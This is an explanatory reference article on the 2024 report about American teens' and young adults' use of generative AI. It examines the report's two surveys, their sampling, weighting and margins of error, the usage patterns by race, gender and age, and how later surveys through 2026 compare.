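# Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI: the 2024 report by Hopelab, Common Sense Media and the Center for Digital Thriving

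## What is the report, and what did each partner do?

*Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* is a 35-page report on how Americans aged 14 to 22 used generative AI in late 2023 and what they expected of it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt. Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health, published the report on 3 June 2024 with the children's media group Common Sense Media and the Center for Digital Thriving at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. The report's headline finding is that 51% of young people had used generative AI at least once, but only 4% used it daily.

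The date of the answers matters more than the date of publication. OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. The main survey ran from 4 October to 14 November 2023, during the first autumn term to begin with ChatGPT available, and ended about two weeks before ChatGPT's first anniversary. The results appeared more than six months later.

The partners gave somewhat different reasons for the work. In the report's press release, Common Sense Media's *New Report Uncovers Young People's Patterns of Use, Excitements, and Concerns* (2024), Hopelab's head of research, Amy Green, said she wanted young people's views to reach those who build and regulate the technology. Amanda Lenhart, her counterpart at Common Sense Media, stressed the risks to privacy, equity and accuracy, and the mental health of LGBTQ+, Black and Latinx youth ("Latinx" is the report's word for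 respondents who identified as Hispanic). Emily Weinstein of the Center for Digital Thriving highlighted some teens' descriptions of using AI for companionship and comfort, which no percentage in the report covers.

### What counted as generative AI

Before the first AI question, respondents to the main survey read a short definition of generative AI as a type of system that makes new pictures, audio and writing, such as a song or a story, when a user prompts it. The main example was ChatGPT, described as a chatbot that can answer questions and hold human-like conversations on virtually any topic. The other two examples were My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, and a photo editing tool that the questionnaire called "Photoshop AI".

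That definition is broad, but the questions about using or not using AI all named ChatGPT and no other product. A teenager who had only used an AI photo effect could easily have answered "never".

The second survey gave no definition. Its single AI question mentioned ChatGPT and My AI as new tools and then asked, "What's one thing adults should know about how teens use artificial intelligence (AI)?" The partners acknowledge in a footnote that the question is about AI in general, but in the text they treat most of the answers as being about generative AI. These include one about making games run faster, which may well refer to something else.

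### The three organisations

Hopelab began over twenty years ago as a research lab exploring the idea of a video game for teenagers with cancer, according to the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, one of its supporters. It now funds, studies and invests in work on the mental well-being of people aged 10 to 25, especially young people of colour and LGBTQ+ youth. The Omidyar Group's *What We Do* lists it among the independent organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up.

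Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit, best known to parents for its age ratings of films, games and apps. It also runs a research programme and lobbies for laws on children and technology. James Steyer founded it and is its chief executive.

The Center for Digital Thriving opened in mid-October 2023, when the main survey was already under way, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Two Big Supporters, a New Research Center Will Help Kids Thrive* (2023). It is part of Project Zero, a Harvard education research group founded in 1967. Its founders, the psychologist Emily Weinstein and the sociologist Carrie James, had spent more than a decade studying teenagers and technology. For their 2022 book *Behind Their Screens*, they repeatedly asked young people, "What are adults missing that you most need us to understand?" Weinstein called that question a cornerstone of their method, and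 the AI question in the second survey has the same form.

### Two surveys made for other purposes

Neither survey was mainly about AI. The one that contributed more, including every percentage in the report, was about social media and mental health. Hopelab had directed two earlier rounds of it, in 2018 and 2020, and developed the third with Common Sense Media. NORC, an independent research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,274 people aged 14 to 22 for this third round, called the NORC survey here. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Madden, Calvin and Hasse, 2024) presented its main results on 21 May 2024, two weeks before the AI report. It reported, for example, that 28% of young people had moderate to severe depressive symptoms and that 24% were on social media almost constantly.

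The AI part of this questionnaire had four multiple-choice questions, which covered how often respondents used generative AI, what they used it for, why some had never used it, and what effect they expected it to have on their lives over the next ten years. Two open-ended questions then asked what excited them about it and what worried them.

The parent survey also included extra interviews with Black, Latinx and LGBTQ+ respondents for the mental health study, which allowed the AI report to compare those groups. Survey respondents had also completed the PHQ-8, a standard eight-item questionnaire on symptoms of depression, and Madden and colleagues used the scores to compare the social media experiences of people with and without symptoms. The AI report breaks its results down by race and ethnicity, LGBTQ+ identity, gender and age, but not by depressive symptoms. This is surprising, because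 its introduction gives worries about youth mental health as a reason for the research. The data could have shown, at least roughly, whether young people with symptoms of depression used AI more.

The second survey came about because the Center's teen advisors told the researchers to look beyond technology if they wanted to understand its connection with mental health, according to the Center for Digital Thriving's *Grind Culture* page. In response, the Center worked with Common Sense Media and the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy at Indiana University on a study of pressure and burnout. For this study, SSRS, a survey and market research firm in Pennsylvania, questioned 1,545 teens aged 13 to 17 in October and November 2023 (the "SSRS survey"). The main results came out in October 2024 as *Unpacking Grind Culture in American Teens*. According to Common Sense Media's *New Survey Shows Young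 People Are Under Pressure* (2024), 81% of teens felt negative pressure in at least one area of life and 27% were struggling with burnout.

The teens' remarks about AI appeared four months before the study they belonged to. Staff at the Center for Digital Thriving had added the question because AI was in the news and they "saw an opportunity", in the words of the Center's *2024 Impact Report*.

Readers can easily confuse the two sources. Nagelhout (2024), in *Students Are Using AI Already. Here's What They Think Adults Should Know*, an article for educators from Harvard's own education school, explains that there were two studies. But the article's list of takeaways says that half of "teens surveyed" use generative AI. That figure covers everyone from 14 to 22, and well over half of the respondents were 18 or older. This error matters little, since the partners found no significant difference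 in use between teens and young adults. It would matter more if someone attached a percentage from the NORC survey to a theme from the SSRS answers, such as companionship, because the partners warn that those answers show what some teens think, not how many think it.

### Who did the work

The credits name the people responsible for each stage. The table arranges them by employer, with "support" for those in a secondary role.

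| Task | Hopelab | Common Sense Media | Center for Digital Thriving | Survey firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the NORC survey | Emma Bruehlman-Senecal, Amy Green, Mike Parent | Amanda Lenhart (support) | – | – |
| Design of the SSRS survey | – | Amanda Lenhart, Supreet Mann | Carrie James, Eduardo Lara, Beck Tench, Emily Weinstein | – |
| Data collection | – | – | – | NORC and SSRS, each for its own survey |
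| Quantitative analysis | Parent, Green; Bruehlman-Senecal, Jayla Stokesberry (support) | Angela Calvin, Alexa Hasse, Lenhart, Mary Madden (support) | – | NORC |
| Qualitative analysis | Stokesberry, Green; Bruehlman-Senecal, Parent (support) | Lenhart, Madden, Calvin, Hasse (support) | Tench, Weinstein, Lara; James (support) | – |
| Writing | Green; Bruehlman-Senecal, Parent, Stokesberry (support) | Lenhart, Calvin, Hasse, Madden (support) | Tench, Weinstein; Lara, James (support) | – |

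Hopelab and NORC produced essentially all of the statistics. The credits list nobody from the Center under the design of the NORC survey or quantitative analysis. In its impact report, the Center describes its share as "contributions to a partners' study on teens and genAI", which complemented the partners' research by asking teens what adults were missing. That description is accurate for the statistics but somewhat understates the Center's role in the text, because two of the three lead writers, Tench and Weinstein, came from the Center, as did three of the five lead analysts of the written answers.

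Common Sense Media was the only partner that worked on both surveys, and Lenhart was the only person who helped design both. Common Sense Media's staff mostly supported others on the AI report. The roles had been reversed in *A Double-Edged Sword*, which Madden, Calvin and Hasse of Common Sense Media wrote with support from Hopelab's team.

Both surveys produced written responses, but the credits list the qualitative analysts as a single group, so it is unclear who read which responses.

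### How young people took part

The partners stress that young people helped shape the research. For the NORC survey, Madden and colleagues report that the team spoke with 39 people aged 14 to 22 in focus groups and interviews, and that another 25 commented in writing on drafts of the questionnaire. The team sought out LGBTQ+, Black and Latino participants. Some of this work took place before the fieldwork and influenced the choice of topics and the wording of questions. After the data were collected, Hopelab brought in a separate group of young people to help interpret the results and advise on which findings to emphasise and how to present them.

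This is more than a token consultation, and testing questions on the people who will answer them is a good way to catch confusing wording. The partners state that they developed the AI questions this way too. But the 39 and the 25 helped with a long questionnaire that was mostly about social media, and there is no separate count for the AI questions. Their involvement also doesn't make the sample more representative, and it gave a small, non-random group some influence over which results became "key findings".

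Teens also gave input on the ideas behind the SSRS survey. Between February and April 2024, 19 other teens, none of whom had taken the survey, discussed its findings in focus groups as part of the study of pressure and burnout.

### Who paid, and what interests the partners had

Hopelab paid for the NORC survey, and Common Sense Media gave additional support for reporting the data. Common Sense Media thanks three funders of the AI report: Jennifer Caldwell, John H.N. Fisher and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that promotes the use of AI and data science for public benefit. Caldwell and Fisher had also funded *A Double-Edged Sword*. The acknowledgements don't name a specific funder for the SSRS survey.

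The Center relied on founding grants from the Susan Crown Exchange, a foundation concerned with preparing young people for a changing world, and Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's organisation. Together they gave $5.5 million in unrestricted funding over four years, according to Inside Philanthropy. Weinstein told the magazine that ordinary research grants can delay a project by 12 to 18 months. Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI similarly calls for quicker research funding and earlier investment in large studies of young people and AI. The argument is reasonable given how fast the technology was changing, though research organisations stand to receive the money.

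Hopelab also has a commercial interest of a kind. In the report, it describes itself as an "impact investor", an investor that seeks social benefit along with financial return. ImpactAlpha's *Key to effective investments in youth mental health* reports that Hopelab's fund, Hopelab Ventures, has invested in almost two dozen start-ups in youth mental health technology, typically putting in $125,000 to $1 million at an early stage. The AI report doesn't recommend any company or product, but its advice on designing chat tools with young people's mental health in mind concerns a market close to the one Hopelab invests in.

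By the time the report came out, Common Sense Media had a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Common Sense Media announced it on 29 January 2024, when Steyer appeared on stage with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The two organisations planned to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for parents, teachers and young people, and to select family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store. The announcement mentioned no payment. The fieldwork had ended in November, so the partnership cannot have affected the answers, and Hopelab and the Center supplied the lead writers. But Common Sense Media staff supported the analysis and the writing, ChatGPT was the survey's main example, and the report does not mention the partnership. The two organisations later proposed rival California ballot measures on children's use of AI, before agreeing in January 2026 to back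 a joint one (Common Sense Media, 2026).

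## How were young people sampled, and how precise are the figures?

NORC drew 517 teens and 441 young adults from its own survey panel. The research company Dynata supplied the other 316 young adults from an opt-in panel of people who had signed up for online surveys. These opt-in interviews make up a quarter of the sample and 42% of the young adults. No teens came from Dynata, so any doubts about opt-in recruitment apply only to ages 18 to 22.

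### Two ways of finding respondents

NORC's AmeriSpeak panel is "probability-based", meaning that NORC chooses households at random, each with a known chance of selection, and invites them to join. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2025), written for a later teen survey that used the same panel, reports that the panel covers about 97% of the US household population. It misses, for example, people who have only a P.O. box and some newly built homes. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview* describes a sub-panel for ages 13 to 17, AmeriSpeak Teen.

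A parent had to give permission before anyone under 18 could take part, so teens whose parents refused or never replied are missing from the sample. Respondents answered online for $7, which NORC raised to $10 for teens in November. They could choose English or Spanish, but only two people chose Spanish, so almost all Latinx respondents answered in English.

Nobody knows how likely a given person was to be included in an opt-in panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes recruitment through sources such as banner ads and social media, and warns of errors, especially for young people and Hispanic adults. This is relevant here because all of Dynata's respondents were aged 18 to 22 and NORC used them partly to reach more Latinx young people.

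Madden and colleagues used Dynata to "oversample", which means interviewing more members of a small group than its share of the population would produce. They report final counts of 346 Black, 375 Latinx and 251 LGBTQ+ respondents, and one person can be in more than one of these groups.

Oversampling from an opt-in panel can make groups harder to compare. If Black young adults came from the opt-in panel more often than white young adults did, comparing the two groups also partly means comparing opt-in respondents with other respondents. Neither of the two reports based on this survey shows results separately by source, so readers can't check how much this affects the comparison.

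NORC also deleted 44 responses before the analysis. These respondents had skipped at least half of the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or given the same answer throughout each grid of questions. These checks don't catch someone who clicks through at a normal pace without reading.

### Calibration and weighting

After the interviews, NORC gave each respondent a weight, a number that determines how much that person's answers count. It set the weights by raking, which adjusts them to match the population on one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. The characteristics were age, gender, race and ethnicity, education (the parents' education, for teens), region and, for young adults only, LGBTQ+ identity. Weighting reduced the influence of the oversampled groups on the overall results, but it did not correct the share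 of LGBTQ+ respondents among the teens.

The opt-in interviews needed a further adjustment, which NORC calls TrueNorth calibration. NORC's *TrueNorth Calibration 2.0* (2023) describes the original version of this method. NORC first weighted the opt-in sample to match population figures, then combined it with the probability sample. It adjusted the combined weights to match demographic benchmarks and a second set of benchmarks from "small area models", which estimate results for small groups by using data from similar groups.

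NORC's calibration is meant to make opt-in respondents resemble the population on characteristics related to the survey's subject, as well as on age or race. This can work well if NORC picks the right characteristics. Madden and colleagues don't list the ones it picked, and the questionnaire was mostly about social media and mental health, so it is unclear whether the calibration improved the results for the AI questions.

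### Response rates

The cumulative response rate was 4.3% for young adults and 2.6% for teens. These figures multiply the losses at every stage since NORC first approached a household:

| Stage | Young adults | Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Household joined the panel | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Household stayed in the panel | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Parent completed the screening questions | – | 30.4% |
| Invited person completed the survey | 25.5% | 51.8% |
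| Cumulative rate | 4.3% | 2.6% |

Teens who received an invitation were twice as likely as young adults to finish the survey. Their cumulative rate is lower only because it includes the parents' stage, which also complicates comparisons with other surveys. AP-NORC reports a cumulative rate of 10.3% for its 2025 teen survey, which seems four times as high, but that calculation has no parents' stage. Without that stage, the 2023 rate for teens would have been about 8.5%.

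When the response rate is low, people who answer a survey may differ a lot from those who don't, though this doesn't prove that the results are wrong. Weighting can remove only the differences linked to the characteristics NORC used. For instance, young people who readily fill in online questionnaires might also be more willing to try a chatbot. The response rates cover only the 958 panel interviews, since no one can calculate a response rate for an opt-in panel.

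### The SSRS sample

The survey behind the teens' messages to adults had a similar mixed design. SSRS says it drew the sample from its own Opinion Panel and added opt-in web panels to oversample Black and LGBTQ+ teens. It reached the 1,545 teens through their parents, and the teens answered online in English or Spanish. Parents reported their child's ethnicity, and the teens answered the questions on sexual orientation and gender identity.

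KSL's *Teens are feeling pressured and burned out, study shows* reports a margin of error of 3 points for the SSRS survey, about half that of the NORC survey. This smaller margin doesn't make the AI report's figures more precise, because the report takes only quotations and themes from the SSRS survey.

### What a margin of 5.9 points means

The NORC survey has a stated margin of error of plus or minus 5.9 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If NORC repeated the survey many times, a range of 5.9 points either side of each result would contain the true figure about 95% of the time, ignoring errors unrelated to sampling. For the 51% who had used generative AI, the range is 45% to 57%. So "about half" is a fair description, but the survey can't establish that users were a majority.

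The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this reference's own, based on the published figures. In a simple random sample, where everyone has the same chance of selection and the same weight, the margin for a proportion *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. For 1,274 people, that maximum is about 2.7 points, less than half the stated margin.

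Weighting and sample design increase the variance of the survey's estimates by a factor of about 4.6. This factor, called the design effect, is the square of the ratio between the two margins of error. Dividing the 1,274 respondents by it gives roughly 276, so for overall percentages the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 276 people.

That loss is large compared with those in two other surveys. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* reports a margin of 3.3 points for 1,391 teens in autumn 2024. This implies a design effect of about 1.6, making the sample about as precise as 880 random interviews. Including opt-in respondents doesn't have to reduce precision that much either. The AP-NORC survey combined 719 panel interviews with 341 opt-in ones and had a margin of 4.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9.

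Oversampling explains only part of the design effect. Black respondents were 27% of the NORC sample, and weighting them down to half that share would by itself produce a design effect of only about 1.1. Madden and colleagues don't say where the rest comes from.

Most of the AI report's percentages describe smaller groups, so their margins of error are wider. The table shows the margin for a result near 50%, first for a simple random sample and then with the full design effect of 4.6.

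| Base | Number | Simple random sample | Full design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,274 | ±2.7 | ±5.9 |
| Users | 632 | ±3.9 | ±8.4 |
| Never used generative AI | 510 | ±4.3 | ±9.3 |
| White users | 225 | ±6.5 | ±14.0 |
| Latinx users | 190 | ±7.1 | ±15.3 |
| Black users | 158 | ±7.8 | ±16.8 |

The last column may overstate the margins of error for some groups. The design effect can be smaller within a subgroup because weights may vary less there than across the whole sample. Results far from 50% also have narrower margins. The 4% figure for daily use of generative AI, for example, has a margin of about 2.3 points even with the full design effect.

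The 5.9 figure is itself somewhat uncertain. It depends partly on NORC's model because, as AP-NORC notes, statisticians have no agreed way to estimate variance when a survey includes opt-in respondents.

### Which differences between groups hold up?

The partners tested differences between groups at the 5% level, meaning they counted a difference as significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the groups were really the same. They don't say how their tests allowed for the design effect.

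Among social media users, 63% of women and girls and 56% of men and boys had at least sometimes come across body-shaming comments, and Madden and colleagues marked this gap as significant. With the full design effect, a gap between two equal halves of that sample would need to be about 12 points to be significant. Even with a generous allowance for rounding, the test must have used a design effect of about 2.1 or less. That may be the correct value for comparisons by gender, or the test may not have taken the whole design effect into account.

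The AI report contradicts itself on whether use differed by gender. In their first key finding, the Center for Digital Thriving and its partners describe the share who had ever used generative AI as similar across gender, but seven pages later they write that more men and boys than women and girls had used it (53% against 48%). The parent report, to which they refer readers for their methods, has a rule that normally reserves wording like "more than" for significant differences.

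The next table, again this reference's own calculation, compares that gap with two others. The report doesn't give the number of respondents by gender, so the first row assumes an even split.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Needed in a simple random sample | Needed with the full design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used: men and boys 53%, women and girls 48% | 5 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Use it to get information: Black users 72%, white users 41% | 31 | 9.5 | 20.4 |
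| Expect a mostly negative impact: LGBTQ+ 28%, cisgender/straight 17% | 11 | 7.5 | 16.1 |

The figures for the two genders are better described as "similar", because the gap between them is borderline even if we assume a simple random sample, the most favourable case. Both percentages are rounded, so the true gap in the sample could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points, and only the top of that range would be significant under that assumption. With the full design effect, the gap is well short of significance. Madden and colleagues also did not mark two five-point gender gaps as significant in their own tables (49% against 54%, and 38% against 43%).

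Even with the full design effect, the range for the true gap in using AI to get information is about 11 to 51 points, well above zero. This is good evidence of a difference in the population these samples represent, but it shows little about the size of that difference. The caveat about opt-in respondents still applies.

The difference in pessimism between LGBTQ+ and cisgender/straight young people is statistically significant if the design effect for that comparison is below about 2.2. That is possible, but readers can't confirm it.

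The number of comparisons is a separate problem. The four multiple-choice questions had 29 answer options in total. Comparing each option by gender, age and LGBTQ+ identity, and between each pair of the three racial and ethnic groups, would take 174 tests. About nine of these would be statistically significant by chance if there were no real differences. The partners mention no correction for this, so an isolated small difference is less reliable than a pattern that recurs across several questions.

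### An unexplained number, and groups left out

The number of LGBTQ+ respondents is also unclear. The chart of expected impacts compares 154 LGBTQ+ with 984 cisgender/straight young people, which leaves 136 of the 1,274 respondents in neither group. The parent report counts 251 LGBTQ+ respondents in the same survey. Madden and colleagues excluded people from LGBTQ+ analyses if they skipped a question on sexual orientation or gender identity or answered "I don't know", but the partners don't explain why the two counts differ.

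Some groups were too small to analyse separately. Nonbinary respondents don't appear in the comparisons by gender, although they count as LGBTQ+ and the partners quote several of them. Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American respondents are in the overall totals but not in the results by race and ethnicity. The three groups shown in those results include 573 of the 632 users, leaving out 59.

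Household income is missing because Madden and colleagues found no consistent way to measure it among people who might be living with their parents, away at college or supporting families of their own. In the AI report's conclusion, the Center for Digital Thriving and its partners raise the concern that generative AI could affect poorer young people differently, but they can't address it without income data. NORC did have the education level of the teens' parents and used it in the weighting. The partners could have used it as a rough substitute for income, but they didn't break down any published results by it.

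## Who used generative AI in late 2023, and for what?

By late 2023, about half of young people had tried generative AI, but few used it regularly. NORC asked all 1,274 respondents how often they used tools "such as ChatGPT". The table shows the answers for everyone and for the three racial and ethnic groups large enough to analyse. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Answer | All | Black | Latinx | White |
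|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost daily or every day | 4% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Once or twice per week | 11% | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Once or twice per month | 12% | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Once or twice per year | 7% | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Only once or twice ever | 17% | 10% | 14% | 21% |
| *Ever used (the rows above)* | 51% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Never | 41% | 37% | 39% | 45% |
| Did not know what the tools were | 8% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

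Only 15% of respondents used the tools at least weekly. A third of users had tried them just once or twice ever. The 7% of respondents who chose "once or twice per year" had probably also used them only once or twice, since ChatGPT was not yet a year old. Together, these two groups make up nearly half of the 51% who had used generative AI.

The share of young people who had ever used generative AI hardly differed by race, but Black and Latinx young people used it more often than white young people. The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners found that 22% of Black, 18% of Latinx and 10% of white young people used it at least weekly. Among those who had ever used the tools, this works out to about 46% of Black users, 35% of Latinx users and 20% of white users. Six in ten white users had used the tools at most once or twice a year, compared with just over a third of Black and Latinx users.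 But Black and Latinx young people were two to three times as likely as white young people not to know what the tools were.

Men and boys were more likely than women and girls to use generative AI once or twice a week (14% vs. 8%). The difference in the share who had ever used it (53% vs. 48%) is too small to be reliable. Frequency of use did not differ significantly by age or LGBTQ+ identity.

### What users did with it

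The 632 users then chose any number of purposes from a list. The last column below gives each purpose's share of all young people, which is its share of users multiplied by 51%.

| Purpose | All users | Black users | Latinx users | White users | All young people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | 53% | 72% | 54% | 41% | 27% |
| Brainstorm ideas | 51% | 68% | 51% | 42% | 26% |
| Help with schoolwork | 46% | 62% | 48% | 40% | 23% |
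| Make pictures or images | 31% | 51% | 39% | 24% | 16% |
| Help in their job | 17% | 33% | 24% | 10% | 9% |
| Make sounds or music | 16% | 42% | 27% | 7% | 8% |
| Write code | 15% | 31% | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| Something else | 8% | – | – | – | 4% |

(The partners give the job figure as 17% in their chart and 16% in their text.)

This question was about whether people "currently use" these tools for each purpose, but the charts describe the results as what users "have used" them for. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once, for an essay six months earlier, might have been unsure how to answer, and some people like this probably ticked the box while others left it empty. The figures may therefore understate how many had ever used generative AI for a given purpose, and they don't cleanly measure current habits either.

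Black users selected an average of 3.6 of the seven named purposes, Latinx users 2.6 and white users 1.7 (each average is the sum of the group's percentages for the seven purposes). Black users were significantly more likely than white users to select each purpose. Latinx users were more likely than white users to select most of them, but the difference was not significant for brainstorming or schoolwork.

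This difference partly reflects the difference in frequency. People who use a tool every week have more current uses for it than people who tried it twice, and white users were more often in the second group. The report doesn't show purposes separately for frequent and occasional users, so it is unclear whether Black and white weekly users would still have differed.

The strangest result is that Black users were six times as likely as white users to say they made sounds or music with AI, although none of the three products in the questionnaire's definition was a music tool. Some respondents may have ticked boxes that didn't apply to them, which is a known risk with the opt-in panel that supplied part of this sample. The general direction of the gaps is more believable than their size, because a later survey without opt-in respondents also found more varied use among Black and Hispanic teens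 (see below).

Differences between other groups were smaller:

- Men and boys more often used the tools to get information (57% against 48% of women and girls), to brainstorm (58% against 48%) and to write code (20% against 10%).
- LGBTQ+ users were less likely than cisgender/straight users to get information (43% against 54%) or brainstorm (41% against 53%), but more likely to make pictures (40% against 29%).
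- Teens made pictures somewhat more often than young adults (35% against 28%). Age made no significant difference to schoolwork, even though the older group included people who had left education.

### Shares of users and shares of everyone

Only about half of each group in this survey had used generative AI tools, so mistaking a percentage of users for a percentage of all young people roughly doubles the figure.

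Among generative AI users, 62% of Black and 40% of white young people got help with schoolwork. Since 48% of Black and 50% of white young people were users, about 30% of all Black young people (0.62 × 48%) and 20% of all white young people (0.40 × 50%) used AI for schoolwork. The share for Latinx young people was about 24%. Black young people were still one and a half times as likely as white young people to use AI for schoolwork, but the gap was 10 percentage points among all young people, compared with 22 among users.

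The Axios story *AI isn't a daily habit yet for teens, young adults* misreported how many respondents used AI for help with schoolwork, and its correction was also wrong. The story originally gave the figure as 40% of all respondents. The editors changed this to 40% of white respondents, 62% of Black respondents and 48% of Latinos. But the 40% is a share of white respondents who used AI, not of all white respondents. A reader of the corrected story would still conclude that about three in five Black young people used AI for schoolwork, when the figure was about three in ten.

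Nagelhout made a different mistake in the article for Harvard's education school, which describes AI use in general as "significantly more likely" among Black and Latinx respondents. The report uses that phrase only about people who had already used generative AI, among whom Black and Latinx users were more likely to use it for most activities. The shares who had ever used it were similar, at 48%, 51% and 50%. Black and Latinx respondents were, however, significantly more likely to use it weekly.

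### Why some had never used it

The 510 respondents who answered "never" could also tick several reasons. The most common was that AI wouldn't be helpful to them (34%). About a quarter associated it with cheating or stealing other people's work (24%), and similar shares didn't know how to use it (23%) or worried about privacy (22%). Smaller shares hadn't known that the tools existed (20%), had heard that they were inaccurate or biased (17%), didn't think they would be fun (13%) or said they had no access (10%). ChatGPT was free, and the partners note that some of this last group may have misunderstood how to get access.

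Some of these non-users had considered the tools and rejected them, while others had hardly come across them. White non-users were more often in the first group. They were about twice as likely as Black non-users to say that AI wouldn't be helpful (36% against 17%) or to worry about privacy (26% against 13%). Black and Latinx non-users were more likely to be unaware of the tools (35% and 28%, against 15% of white non-users). Latinx non-users don't clearly belong to either group, though, because 40% of them thought AI wouldn't be helpful.

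Young adults were more likely than teens to object to cheating or stealing (29% vs. 16%) and inaccuracy or bias (20% vs. 12%), while teens more often hadn't known the tools existed (27% vs. 16%). There were no significant differences by gender.

LGBTQ+ non-users stood out most. Compared with cisgender/straight non-users, far more of them thought AI wouldn't be fun (36% against 9%) or had heard that it was inaccurate or biased (34% against 14%), and more associated it with cheating or stealing (36% against 22%). The sample probably included no more than about 100 LGBTQ+ non-users, so these percentages are rough. LGBTQ+ users, however, were keener than others on making pictures with AI. LGBTQ+ young people may therefore have been more divided about the technology than others, which an average for the whole group would not show.

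The answers about awareness also call into question the headline figure that 8% of young people didn't know what generative AI tools were. According to the report's appendix, only people who knew what the tools were but had never used them were asked why they hadn't. Yet a fifth of this group said they hadn't known the tools existed. They had probably just learned about them from the questionnaire's definition, so they could honestly answer "never" and then say they hadn't known about them.

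A fifth of 41% is about 8%. Adding this to the reported 8% means that roughly 16% of young people had been unaware of generative AI before the survey. The same calculation gives about 28% for Black, 21% for Latinx and 12% for white young people.

Among young people who knew about the tools, about 67% of Black, 65% of Latinx and 57% of white respondents had tried them. Differences of this size could be chance in such small groups. If the differences are real, the overall shares of users were nearly equal by race only because lower awareness among Black and Latinx young people offset greater interest among those who were aware.

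### What later surveys found

Use has grown a great deal since then, though it is hard to say exactly how much. In a survey of 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots and 28% did so daily (Faverio and Sidoti, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 2025). The closest figures for young adults are in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which found that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used chatbots in February 2026 and 31% used them daily.

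Common Sense Media has since started its own series. The first survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% used AI and 24% used it daily, though the 24% may be a share of users rather than of all children surveyed. A second survey of the same age range, about screen media in general, included questions on using AI chatbots and companions in free time. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a page from Common Sense Media's new research institute, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 65% had used them, including 77% of teens.

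| Survey | Date | Ages | What counted as use | Use | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC survey | Oct–Nov 2023 | 14–22 | Having used generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, at least once | 51% | 4% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | Sept–Oct 2025 | 13–17 | "Ever" using an AI chatbot | 64% | 28% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | 18–29 | "Ever" using AI chatbots | 66% | 31% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 9–17 | Using or interacting with any type of AI | 86% | 24% |
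| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published Oct 2026 | 9–17 | Having used chatbots or companions in free time | 65% | – |

These figures don't form a trend line because the surveys covered different age groups and defined "AI" differently. The March 2026 survey included the summaries that search engines show above their results, which 75% of the children had used or interacted with. If only chatbots are counted, the figure drops from 86% to 67%. Common Sense Media warns that its figures from different studies are not strictly comparable.

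The two surveys also measured use differently. Faverio and Sidoti asked teens "Do you ever use" a chatbot, and someone who had tried ChatGPT twice and given up could fairly say no, but the 2023 survey counts that person as a user. Excluding people who had used the tools only once or twice lowers the 2023 figure from 51% to 34%, so the rise to 64% may be larger than it looks.

Daily use rose from 4% in 2023 to between 24% and 31% in later surveys, even though the 2023 option, "almost daily or every day", was slightly broader than the later ones. The increase is too large for differences in wording to explain.

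The best series on a single question comes from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), which reports the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who had ever used ChatGPT. That share rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, and was 61% in 2026 after a change in wording. The 33% is well below the NORC survey's 51% for the same year. Pew's older age range and restriction to ChatGPT could account for much of the gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat 51% as exact.

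#### Schoolwork

The choice of base matters for schoolwork too. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the same autumn 2025 survey as Faverio and Sidoti, found that 85% of chatbot users, or 54% of all teens, had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Among all respondents, the share rose from about 23% in 2023 to 54% in 2025. Comparing the 46% of users in 2023 with the 54% of all teens in 2025 would make the rise look modest.

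Use was higher again by spring 2026. In Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a NORC survey of 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17, 70% used AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 63% got answers from AI in some form, including 25% who used an answer as it was, and 77% used AI for help without direct answers, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. At least 40% did both. The headline of the press release, Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), is stronger than these results support.

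#### Race, gender and income

Faverio and Sidoti found that in autumn 2025 roughly seven in ten Black and Hispanic teens used chatbots, compared with 58% of white teens. Daily use was 35% among Black teens, 33% among Hispanic teens and 22% among white teens.

This is less of a change from 2023 than it seems. In 2023, 38% of Black, 37% of Latinx and 29% of white young people had already used the tools more than once or twice. Awareness had also spread by 2025, when McClain and colleagues found that only 5% of teens had heard nothing about chatbots. If low awareness was limiting the number of Black and Latinx users in 2023, we would expect a gap like this once nearly everyone knew about the tools.

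In 2025, about 60% of all Black teens and 49% of all white teens had used chatbots for schoolwork, a gap of 11 points, close to the 10 points of 2023. Among chatbot users, the shares were about 87% and 84%. In 2023, Black and white young people were equally likely to use AI but differed in what they used it for. By 2025, most of the gap came from Black teens being more likely to use chatbots at all. The change from "currently use" to "ever used" may have contributed to this shift.

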